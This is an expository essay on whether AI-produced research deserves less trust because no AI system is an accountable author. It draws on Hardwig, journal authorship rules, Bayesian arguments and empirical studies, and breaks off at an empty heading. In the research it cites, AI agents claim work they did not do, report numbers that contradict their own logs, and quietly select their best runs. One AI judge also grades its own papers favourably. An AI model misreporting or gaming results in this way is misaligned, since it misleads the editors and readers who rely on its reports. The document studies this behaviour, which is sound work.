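# Missing author accountability as a reason to discount AI-produced research

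## What an accountable author is, and why AI systems are said not to be one

Scientists rely on many findings that they have not checked and often could not check. On one account, this is reasonable because a named author can explain the work to a doubter, loses standing if it turns out careless or false, and can withdraw it. AI systems now produce research too. The term "AI-produced research" covers any work whose question, method, analysis or proof came mainly from an AI system, whoever's name is on it. No AI system answers for its work in the ordinary sense, so some people conclude that AI-produced findings deserve less trust than a human team's, even if they are no more likely to be wrong.

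Suppose an editor receives two reports, the "paired reports", in the same week. Both describe the same kind of experiment, a test of whether a new compound slows the growth of tumour cells in a dish, and both report that it does. A named university team produced the first. For the second, an AI system working without close supervision chose the compound, planned the test, analysed the readings and wrote the text. Other laboratories have repeated a large sample of earlier reports from each source and found that 10% from each were wrong. If the editor knows nothing else, each report has a 90% chance of being right. She must still decide whether to print them, and whether to treat the AI system's report more cautiously because nobody is accountable for it.

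Treating the AI system's report with more reserve on that ground alone would be a provenance penalty, which is a discount that a reader applies to a finding because of who or what produced it, beyond what its content and evidence justify. The example assumes error-rate parity, meaning that AI-produced and human findings of the same kind are wrong equally often, in this case 10% of the time. If the AI system had been wrong 20% of the time, the editor would have had a statistical reason to discount its report, regardless of accountability. Because the rates are equal, she would need some other reason to discount it.

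### Why scientists rely on work they cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig set out the problem in two papers. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that B's belief in a claim is rational if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, even if B could not follow A's reasons. For this, B needs grounds for thinking that A has carried out the necessary inquiry.

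Hardwig held that B's reasons are not themselves evidence for the claim. In his view, the case for the claim is no stronger once B learns that A has evidence, and a chain of such appeals has to end with someone who holds the evidence. In the usual probabilistic sense of evidence this looks wrong, since word from a source that is right nine times in ten ought to raise B's probability. Hardwig granted in a footnote that the dispute depends on what one means by evidence, and he insisted only that B's reasons depend on A's. The difference matters for the paired reports because the AI system's record may serve B as well as the team's if B wants a reliable indicator, but may not if B needs the chain to end with a person who has reasons.

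Scientists are in B's position as much as anyone. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that the team had spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Hardwig reported that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. Scientists also don't usually repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and seems fishy. Hardwig took the horror that follows the exposure of a fraud as a sign of how much researchers' own work depends on work they have not verified.

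He also described when a reader may properly look past the argument to the person making it. A layman can refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such complaints count for less among peers, because peers can test the argument itself. So an editor should give weight to the source of a report roughly to the extent that she and her reviewers cannot check its contents. The source matters little for a short proof that a referee can follow line by line, but a good deal for the cell experiments, where a referee sees a table of growth rates and not the dishes.

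In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig argued that this trust rests on character. The person who trusts depends on the other to be truthful, competent and conscientious, and to have a fair sense of the limits of their own knowledge. Baghramian and Panizza, in *Expertise and the Ethics of Trust*, draw on the same paper for the point that this kind of trust applies to a person's beliefs and reasons, whereas trust in general applies to actions.

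A scrupulous scientist whom nobody could question or punish would still have the character that Hardwig describes, but would not be accountable. Accountability matters because a reader seldom knows an author well enough to judge character directly, and can more easily find out whether the author is named on the paper, has a post to lose and replies to letters. Philosophers disagree about how far self-interest explains trustworthiness. Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, sets out the limits of the dominant rational-choice account, which holds that we trust people because it is in their interest to be trustworthy, and gives a role to their sense of duty as well.

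### Answerability, sanction and correction

Accountability combines answerability, exposure to sanctions and the duty to correct. Answerability is being able to explain and defend the work when someone questions it. A sanction is a penalty, such as lost reputation or a publishing ban, for whoever is responsible for bad work. The duty to correct covers admitting an error, publishing a correction and, if the error is serious enough, withdrawing the paper.

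An early rule of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, covered both answerability and correction. Miller quotes it at length in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*. Authors had to have taken enough part in the work to "defend the content of the article", including the data. They also had to be willing to publicly admit errors and give the reasons for them, and, if a co-author had committed fraud, to state its nature and extent.

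A comparison by the philosopher Robert Pennock in American Scientist (2024) shows the role of sanction more clearly. He wrote that signing a paper is like endorsing a cheque, because the scientist vouches for having checked the protocols, data and calculations, and will stand by them. Researchers caught inventing data are like forgers whose cheques have bounced, and their endorsement is worthless from then on. Pennock also separated two senses of "responsible" that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. Brake failure may be responsible for a crash in the sense of having caused it, but only someone like the mechanic can be to blame for it. On his view, an AI system can be responsible for a mistake in the sense of having caused it, but it can't be to blame, at least not yet.

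Authors are responsible for correcting errors in their work even when they are not to blame for them. Computational Complexity's *Responsibility* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, gives examples such as a chip that calculates wrongly or a faulty theorem in somebody else's paper. The author still has to acknowledge the problem, fix it and try to avoid a repeat.

One of these functions can be present without the others, so it helps to keep them separate. If three of the forty dishes in each of the paired reports are missing from the final analysis, the editor can write to the university team and ask why. She may also be able to ask the AI system and get a fluent reply, but the system has no career that a bad reply would damage. If both papers turn out to be wrong, she can retract either one herself, whether or not the team or the system agrees. A dead author can neither reply nor be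 sanctioned, and journals do not withdraw a dead author's papers on those grounds.

### The rules on authorship

The ICMJE's current rules, in ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, set four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
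3. final approval of the version for publication;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about its accuracy or integrity are properly investigated and resolved.

The fourth criterion is less demanding than the older rule. An author does not have to be able to defend every number, only to make sure that somebody looks into it, which a member of a 99-author team could do. The committee adds that authors should be able to identify which colleagues are responsible for the other parts of the work. It also says that the corresponding author should be available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data.

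Chatbots do not meet this standard. In January, ICMJE (2026) announced an update with a new section on AI, which now covers AI-assisted tools of every kind. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars all such tools from the author list because an author must answer for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality, and a tool cannot. Humans are therefore responsible for whatever they submit. The page also advises authors to review AI output carefully because it can be incorrect, incomplete or biased. This warning depends on how often the tools err, so it would lose its force if they erred as rarely as people do, but the bar on authorship would remain.

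The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and good practice, took the same position earlier. On 13 February 2023, it stated that AI tools cannot be authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (COPE, 2023). It added that, as non-legal entities, they can neither declare conflicts of interest nor manage copyright. It holds human authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including the parts that a tool produced. COPE's *Authorship and AI tools* still had the same wording in July 2026, although AI systems had become much stronger in those three years. The publications committee of the American Mathematical Society (AMS) has also adopted the statement, according to AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

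Mathematicians later published a fuller statement of their own, shortly after OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved the "unit distance" problem in geometry. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) list among their field's values that results belong to specific authors who "assume responsibility for their correctness". They write that when mathematicians use automated techniques in published work, this responsibility "remains exclusively with the human authors", and that credit should also stay with humans. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

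The Declaration also calls for extra safeguards on automated results, such as human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, and outside review before submission. It justifies them mostly by the risk of error, since current techniques produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the same rationale and reports that journal editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. The Declaration therefore supports closer scrutiny of AI-produced mathematics as it stood in mid-2026, but it gives much less support for discounting AI work whose error rate matches that of human work.

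All these rules address whether a journal may list an AI system as an author. The editor with the paired reports has to decide whether to believe the AI system's finding less, or use it less, and the rules don't settle that. No journal lists a microscope as an author, and nobody doubts its images for that reason. A defender of the discount will fairly reply that a microscope has a user who answers for what it shows. But the rules also assume that some human has signed. As it stands, the AI system's report could not appear in a journal that follows the ICMJE until a person agreed to answer for it, and the rules contain no estimate of how likely the report is to be true in the meantime.

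The rules extend beyond the author list in two places. The ICMJE does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source in a reference. Under COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines, as Library Learning Space (2025) summarises them, journals should retract work when they cannot verify its authorship or when accountability is uncertain. These rules govern what journals publish and keep, and a retraction on those grounds does not show that the result was wrong.

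### From missing accountability to a discount

The argument for a provenance penalty has to supply what the authorship rules leave out. Laid out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. A reader who cannot check a finding has to rely on its source.
2. Such reliance is reasonable partly because the source is accountable.
3. An AI system running without close supervision is not accountable, and nobody has taken on accountability in its place.
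4. So the reader has less reason to rely on its report than on a human team's report of the same kind.
5. The shortfall remains even if the two sources are wrong equally often.
6. So the reader should apply a provenance penalty to the AI system's report under error-rate parity.

Hardwig's papers support the first premise well, at least for experiments like those in the paired reports. The second premise can be read in two ways. Accountability may matter as a means, because people who must answer for their work take more care and make fewer mistakes. That benefit should already be reflected in the error rate, so an editor who knows that both rates are 10% has already counted it. Or accountability may matter in its own right, as part of what makes it reasonable to take someone's word at all. The fifth step follows only on this second reading, or if accountability has some benefit that an error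 rate doesn't measure, and most of the dispute is about this point.

The third premise has critics too. Miller argues that if a language model can make a real scientific contribution, it can also be held responsible for its errors. Such models already defend their output and apologise for mistakes with reasons, and false statements have lost them reputation and money. For him, the test of authorship should be whether failures can lead to scientific improvement, regardless of how institutions enforce it. His examples support answerability better than sanction, since the company that sells the model loses the money and customers. An apology on request also corrects little if the paper stays as it was. But he is right that the usual rules state the premise without much argument, and that human authors often escape sanction as well.

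The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "rely on" can refer to either credence or acceptance. Credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Acceptance is deciding to use the claim as a basis for publishing, building or acting, and it depends on the stakes as well as on credence. A credence of 90% in the tumour result may be plenty for ordering a second batch of the compound but far too low for giving it to patients. Frost-Arnold makes a related distinction within trust, which she treats as sometimes a matter of belief and sometimes of acceptance in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense of taking something as given when deciding what to do.

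If the editor applied a penalty on credence, she would put the AI system's report at, say, 80% and the team's at 90%. She would then need to explain why she expects 20 errors in every 100 such reports when the checks found 10. If she applied a penalty on acceptance, she would leave both at 90% but ask for something more before printing the AI system's report, perhaps a repeat of the experiment by an outside laboratory. She might ask for this because, if the result is wrong, there may be nobody to tell her about the three missing dishes.

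## Check whether the error rates are equal, and what follows if they are

Once an editor knows how often a source is wrong about a given kind of claim, learning whether anyone is accountable for the claim should not change how confident she is in it. This is the strongest argument against a provenance penalty, and it follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for calculating how probable a claim is given the evidence.

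### Why a known error rate leaves nothing to discount

Suppose the university team behind the first of the paired reports chooses its compounds so well that one in four really does slow tumour cells. It reports a slowing for 81% of the compounds that work and, through bad luck or bad technique, for 3% of those that don't. Out of 4,000 compounds, the 1,000 that work lead to 810 correct reports, and the other 3,000 lead to 90 false ones. So 90 of the team's 900 reports are wrong, which is the 10% that the other laboratories found. Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities:

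P(works | reported) = (0.81 × 0.25) / (0.81 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.75) = 0.90

The AI system searches more widely, and only one in ten of its compounds works. But it is stricter about what counts as a slowing. It reports a slowing for 81% of the working compounds and only 1% of the others. Out of 10,000 compounds, it produces 810 correct reports and 90 false ones, so its reports are also right 90% of the time.

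Careers and signatures don't appear in either calculation. If accountability makes a report more likely to be true, it must do so by changing one of three numbers: the share of tested compounds that work, the share of working compounds that the source reports, or the share of useless ones that it reports by mistake. The error rate already reflects all three. One fact "screens off" another when, once you know the first, the second no longer changes the probability of the claim. Here the error rate screens off accountability:

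P(works | reported, 10% error rate, accountable) = P(works | reported, 10% error rate, not accountable) = 0.90

Nobody was accountable for any of the AI system's earlier reports, and 90% of them were still right.

A penalty on credence would also count the benefit of accountability twice. Suppose that a team would be wrong 20% of the time if it didn't have to answer for its work, but is wrong only 10% of the time because it does. Suppose that an AI system is also wrong 10% of the time, perhaps because it runs every analysis several times. An editor who gives the team's report 90% credence has already included the effect of accountability. If she gives the system's report only 80% because the system isn't accountable, she treats it as if it were wrong as often as the team would be without accountability.

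The argument works only if somebody has counted the errors. An editor with no track record for the AI system might think its error rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. She should then expect it to be wrong 20% of the time, so a credence of 80% would be reasonable. Missing accountability could be one of her reasons to suspect the higher rate, but this reason is statistical and would disappear once enough checks had put the rate at 10%.

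Showing that two error rates are equal takes many checks. If laboratories repeated 100 reports from each source and found ten errors in each set, the true rates could still differ by about eight percentage points in either direction, at the usual 95% confidence. Narrowing that margin to two points would take about 1,700 repeats per source.

### What the two rates have to have in common

Even if both overall error rates are 10%, the paired reports deserve the same credence only if the rates cover the same kind of claim and come from reports that were selected for release in the same way. The errors also have to be equally serious and equally easy to find. Anyone who relies on more than one report also needs to know whether the errors are independent.

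The kind of claim matters even in the example above. If the editor learns that the AI system tested a compound from the team's own shortlist, where one in four works, the editor should have 96% confidence in its report, not 90%, because the system raises fewer false alarms. The kind of claim can also lower the editor's confidence. Suppose three quarters of the system's past reports were about close relatives of known drugs and 2% of those were wrong, while the remaining quarter were about new classes of compound and 34% of those were wrong. The overall error rate is still 10%, but an editor with a report on a new class should use 34%.

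AI systems seem to be uneven in this way. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, surveyed work up to June 2026 and concluded that AI is strongest on structured tasks whose results can be checked from outside the system, and much weaker at new ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement. A system's record on routine work may therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of an ambitious paper. It may also be a poor guide to a new version of the same system, since a developer can replace the underlying model overnight.

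Selection before release can also spoil a comparison. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that generating a paper automatically is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Agents can be selective too. In the InnovationEval test described in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed this. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that the task did not allow.

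Human teams also leave failed experiments unpublished. The 10% figure applies to the report an editor is considering only if the laboratories that measured it sampled reports selected in the same way. If they checked only the reports that a company was proud of, the figure does not apply to the rest of the system's output.

Error rates also don't measure how serious the errors are. A report that a compound slows tumour growth by 30% is wrong if the true figure is 27%, and so is a report that a compound slows tumour growth when it actually speeds it up. If the team makes mostly the first kind of mistake and the AI system mostly the second, the AI system's mistakes do much more harm even though the rates are equal.

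Measured error rates leave out the errors that checkers miss. If checkers find nine in ten of the human errors but only half of the AI system's, a measured rate of 10% for each means true rates of about 11% and 20%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a gap: AI agents may make "alien mistakes", unlike those human reviewers have learned to look for. This is an argument about AI safety research, where results are hard to check, and not a measurement. It is weaker for the paired reports, because a laboratory can repeat the experiment and see whether the cells grow more slowly without having to spot the flaw, and stronger when the only check is a referee reading the text.

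### Errors that come in clusters

Two errors are independent if the presence of one doesn't make the other more likely. Human teams share some errors, for instance when they all buy the same mislabelled cells. But if one AI system produces a hundred reports, a fault in how it reads growth curves could appear in any of them.

The effect is easy to calculate. If each of *n* reports has a probability *p* of being wrong and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the number wrong is

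*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Among 100 reports with a 10% error rate, the expected number wrong is 10, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the variance is 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so the number wrong will usually fall between 4 and 16. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two errors, the variance is 9 × 30.7, or about 276, and the standard deviation is about 16.6.

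A correlation of 0.3 could arise if the reports come in batches, perhaps one for each version of the system's software, and a shared fault spoils 37% of the reports in 27% of the batches while the other batches have no errors. The long-run error rate would be 10%, but the rate within any one batch would be either 0% or 37%.

Correlated errors don't change the editor's credence in a single report, which should stay at 90% if nothing is known about its batch. They matter to someone who relies on several reports. Suppose a researcher's project needs at least one of two reports to be right. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if the errors are independent, but 3.7% if they have a correlation of 0.3. If the project needs both reports to be right, the same correlation helps, raising the chance of that from 81% to 83.7%, because successes cluster too.

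Correlation between errors also makes the 10% harder to establish. Laboratories that checked 100 reports from a single batch would probably find no errors and conclude that the system was nearly perfect. *SynthAVE* (2026), which deals with the automatic labelling of products for online shops, gives the usual correction: divide the sample size *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation, to get the equivalent number of independent observations. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 reports are equivalent to about three independent ones. Checkers therefore have to spread their sample over many versions and topics.

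The nearest measurements for judging whether 0.3 is realistic come from panels of language models that grade or label the same material. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28 across subsets of judges, and a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The product-labelling study found correlations of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families.

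Switching to another company's model helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. So when a second AI system confirms the first one's answer, an editor has less evidence that the answer is right than if the two systems' errors were independent.

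All these studies measured how often different models go wrong on the same question. The batch example concerns one system's errors on different questions, which could be more or less correlated. There is some evidence that different research agents would also make the same mistakes. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, and the models converged on similar ones. Similar hypotheses need not be wrong, but if one is, several systems may be wasting effort on it at once.

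### What researchers have measured so far

The ideal study would give the same questions to AI systems and human teams, hide who did what, repeat every experiment and count the failures. The studies below instead counted other things, such as numbers that didn't match the records, references that nobody could find, and conclusions that didn't follow.

The most detailed evidence is about whether an AI-produced paper matches the work behind it. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 open problems in computational science. The problems came from researchers, most with ties to US national laboratories, who also stated the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Each agent attempted every problem, which produced 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because the agent claimed work it had not done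 or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

The 84% failure rate is the share of papers that broke at least one integrity condition, not the share of findings that were false. Some breaches were small. For example, one agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320. The AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents, and its own papers did best. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

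The average also hides large differences between systems. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. An editor who knew which agent wrote a paper would learn very little from the average.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked by hand where individual numbers in 18 of the papers came from. Of 211 reported results, 158 were traceable to the right place in the agent's files. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one case, the agent presented a standard deviation from another experiment as its method's error. The remaining 6 were not in the files, which doesn't prove that the agent invented them. The sample deliberately included more of the numbers that an automatic checker had already matched, so the 53 unsupported numbers out of 211 don't give an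 error rate. After correction for this, the traceable share was roughly 77% in one sample and 69% in the other.

Human papers contain faulty numbers too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount that a program called statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers from the statistics printed beside them, and about half the papers had at least one that didn't match. This test is much easier to pass than the one in the study of AI agents, because statcheck only checks a paper against itself, while that study checked papers against complete logs and result files, which human authors seldom release. Nobody knows how many numbers in human papers come from the wrong run, so it would be unfair to assume that almost none do.

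Many papers submitted to Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author of every paper, had references that could not be verified. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report that an automatic search matched every reference in only 111 of the 253 complete submissions, or about 44%. The other 142 each had at least one reference that might not exist. The search may have missed some real works, and the organisers report no comparable search of human papers.

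Humans could be co-authors, so the figures also don't describe AI systems working alone. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions but in only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Human help may have improved the papers, or better researchers may have chosen to stay more involved. Also, a made-up reference does not make a paper's finding false.

A paper can have accurate numbers and real references and still draw the wrong conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving an AI agent the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The original authors then graded the results and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals, found none that worked and concluded that no such signals exist. The researchers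 found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had answered the same questions themselves. But concluding from a few failed attempts that no such signals exist is a mistake whether a person or an AI makes it, and checking the numbers would not have caught it.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to search 2,500 published papers by human researchers in the same field for mistakes. The model flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. It found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers at one leading conference, 30.8% at another and 36.0% in a journal. All of these papers had passed peer review, while most of the agents' papers in the other studies had not. The percentages also depend on how often the model raises false alarms and how many mistakes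 it misses.

Replication projects come closer to what the editor needs, because they repeat the experiment. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites two older projects, in which 36% of psychology findings and 61% of experimental economics findings held up. A failed replication does not prove that the original was wrong, and a high human failure rate in psychology is not evidence of one in cell biology. Still, these figures are a reason to doubt that accountable authors are nearly always right.

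Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran groups of AI agents on problems in optimisation theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the output they had checked, but expected a full review to take months. Unless they chose what to check at random, we can infer little about the error rate in the rest.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compared AI and human researchers directly. AI agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of language models. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. However, the agents could keep improving their methods against a benchmark, while each person got one attempt. The result is good evidence that agents can find effective methods when they have a benchmark to test them on, but it doesn't show how often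 agents' claims are false.

None of these studies shows that error rates are equal in any field. In mathematics, the author's error rate makes almost no difference once a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step, has accepted the proof. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the author claims to have proved. For AI-produced papers in computational science, the evidence supports real caution about any number that nobody has traced to its source. It doesn't support a single figure for all AI systems, and it may not support the same caution a year from now.

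### Worries that an average conceals

People often say that an AI system deserves less trust even if it has a good record, because it is a strange kind of author. Some of their concerns are about things a more detailed record would show. If a complete list of the system's errors would settle a concern, that concern is a statistical reason for less trust, even if the overall error rate equals the human one. The list would give each error's topic, seriousness and software version, how the report came to be released, and which other reports shared the fault.

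Four objections to AI-produced research would apply equally to a human institute with the same pattern of errors, so none of them is a provenance penalty. The fear that an AI system will fail bizarrely concerns how serious its errors are and how easily a reviewer can spot them. The fear that it can't detect when a topic is beyond its competence concerns its error rate on unfamiliar topics. The complaint that one fault could spread through a whole literature concerns correlation between errors, and the suspicion that somebody picked the report from a thousand attempts concerns selection.

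They also require different responses. An editor worried about unfamiliar topics should lower her confidence only in reports on those topics. If she is worried about shared faults, she can keep her confidence in each report at 90% but not count ten reports from the same system as ten separate pieces of support.

Two other worries would remain even if the list were complete. One comes from Hardwig's idea that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has reasons for the claim. A count of errors can't provide that. The other is that the 10% error rate describes reports as they arrive, before anyone has asked questions about them. The editor can learn from the record how often such reports are wrong, but not why three dishes are missing from this one.

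## Find out who can answer questions about the work

Questioning the author can help the editor judge whether this report is one of the nine in ten that are right. If the cells in the three missing dishes died of contamination before anyone measured them, leaving out those dishes was reasonable. If the author dropped the dishes because their cells grew quickly despite the compound, the result may depend on the omission. Neither explanation is in the paper, so the editor has to ask.

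Questions also test whether an author understands the work. An author who knows why the compound should work can usually predict what half the dose would do, and can explain why the untreated dishes grew more slowly than usual. Sometimes an author rechecks a step to defend it and finds that it's wrong.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the editor receives 1,000 reports with a gap like the missing dishes, and 100 of them are wrong. The authors can give a good reason for the gap, one that she can check, for 80% of the correct reports and 20% of the wrong ones. She gets 720 good answers about correct reports and 20 about wrong ones, so a report with a good answer has a 97% chance of being right (720 out of 740). A report without one has a 69% chance (180 out of 260).

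Averaged over both outcomes, her credence is still 90%, so being able to ask doesn't make a report more credible in advance. It does let her sort the reports. If she prints only those with good answers, the share of printed reports that are wrong will fall from 10% to 2.7%, but she will turn away 180 sound reports.

If there is nobody to ask, her credence should stay at 90%. Lowering it to 69% would be right only for an author who could have explained the gap and didn't. The lack of anyone to question costs her a check on the report, but it isn't a sign that the report is wrong. (Whether it also gives her less reason to believe the report in the first place is a separate, philosophical question.)

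Asking questions about a report helps only if good answers are harder to give when the report is wrong. Suppose an AI system can produce a satisfying explanation for 95% of its correct reports and 90% of its wrong ones. A satisfying explanation would raise the editor's confidence that a report is correct only from 90% to 90.5%.

### How often human authors answer

The closest evidence to the paired reports comes from cancer research. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The replication team couldn't write a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone, so they sent questions and draft protocols to the original authors. Those authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at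 all or never replied.

The helpful answers contained facts that no reader could have worked out. One paper did not specify which of several strains of genetically altered mice the team had used. Its authors supplied the stock numbers, the age of the mice, the details of the injections and the raw data. They also sent the criteria for putting the animals down, which had determined how long the experiment ran. Other authors were only partly helpful, including one who answered most questions fully but replied to a request for specific details that "a standard procedure was used". Authors who received more questions were only slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.20 across experiments).

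Even good answers were often not enough, since an author may not know which detail made an experiment work. The replicators began 76 experiments with protocols that outside experts had reviewed, and had to change the protocol in 51 of them. In one case they followed the original authors' suggestions and still couldn't get enough cells to carry the gene they needed, so they gave up.

Other researchers have asked authors for data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, contacted authors from 1,792 papers that said the data would be shared, and 93% declined or did not reply. *Data sharing statements* reports similar requests in clinical research, and *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* reports requests to authors who had pooled the results of earlier trials. Hussey (2025),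 in *Data is not available upon request*, contacted at least two authors per paper for every paper in a small area of psychology. Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, mostly asked for unreported results or clarifications of brain-imaging studies, which is closer to what the editor wants.

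| Study | Requests | Replied | Gave what the researchers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 papers, for data | 14% | 7% |
| *Data sharing statements* | 419 authors, for data | 33% | 10% (able or willing to share) |
| *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* | 118 authors, for data and code | 23% | 19% (some or all of it) |
| Hussey | 52 papers, for data | 83% | 27% |
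| Müller and colleagues | 377 requests, for results or clarifications | 52% | 29% |

Some authors had good reasons to refuse, such as patient confidentiality, and an author who can't release data may still be able to explain it. Silence is weak evidence that a paper is wrong, because many authors never see the question. Müller and colleagues found that the odds of a reply were less than half as high when they used the address printed in the paper, and about eight times as high when they knew the author personally. Hussey found authors who had retired, gone on leave or left academia. Sixteen told him to ask somebody else, and some co-authors contradicted one another about whether the data existed.

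Promising to share data didn't make authors more likely to share it, either. In Hussey's sample, authors shared data for 3 of the 18 papers that offered it on request and for 8 of the 31 that had no statement about data. The sample is too small to show that a promise makes sharing less likely, but it gives no reason to rely on one.

All these researchers wrote to authors whose papers were already in print. The editor is in a stronger position, because an author who ignores her can lose the publication. She should get the answers and the data before she accepts the paper. She should also check the revised manuscript for promised changes rather than rely on the letter that comes with it, because Kong and colleagues warn that authors' replies to reviewers can promise revisions that nobody later makes.

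### What an AI system can answer

It is much easier to get a reply from an AI system, which answers within seconds and can take a twentieth question with little more effort than the first. Unlike a human team, it can also start again from the same point without remembering the earlier result. The editor can have it repeat the analysis with the three dishes included, or run the whole analysis ten times and count how often the conclusion changes.

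Errington and colleagues call a finding reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, robust if other reasonable analyses of those data agree, and replicable if new data agree. Rerunning the AI system tests only reproducibility and robustness. Testing replicability requires a laboratory to check whether the compound slows the growth of a fresh set of cells.

An AI system's other advantage is its log, which can contain every instruction, file and failed attempt and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Lee and colleagues didn't have to question the agent that overstated its training, because its log contained the true figure. The university team may have only a notebook and the recollections of a student who has since left. But a log covers only the steps the software carried out or observed. If a technician knocked over a dish and didn't write it down, the log won't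 show why the dish is missing.

Logs can also be too long for anyone to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a run that OpenAI announced in September 2026, in which about ten thousand agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and wrote roughly 100 billion words. At 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need about 760 years to finish. Logs that long are useful only if somebody has indexed them or can search them for the step in question.

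The system may also have no memory of the work, because a language model normally keeps nothing from a session unless someone saves the record and supplies it again. If the editor asks about the missing dishes in a new session, the system can only read the paper and suggest a plausible reason, as any well-informed stranger could. If she gives it the log, it can look up the actual reason, but so can another AI system or a person willing to read it.

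Sometimes outsiders can't question the system at all. The developer may have retired the model by the time a reader has a question, or may never have released it. The Navier–Stokes run used an internal OpenAI model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its Claude model had proved a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which has been unsolved since 1859. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the staff member who gave the model the task had no mathematical training and left every mathematical choice to the model.

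Starting the run did not by itself enable that person to defend the proof. But mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and a proof assistant checked every step. People who had no part in producing a proof can learn to answer questions about it by studying it. This is harder with an experiment, because they can't recover details that nobody recorded.

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publishing assumes that an author has checked the work before a reviewer sees it. A researcher whose agents produce more than the researcher can read hasn't done this. So the editor can't assume that the person named as author of an AI-produced paper can answer her questions.

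### Whether the explanation is the real one

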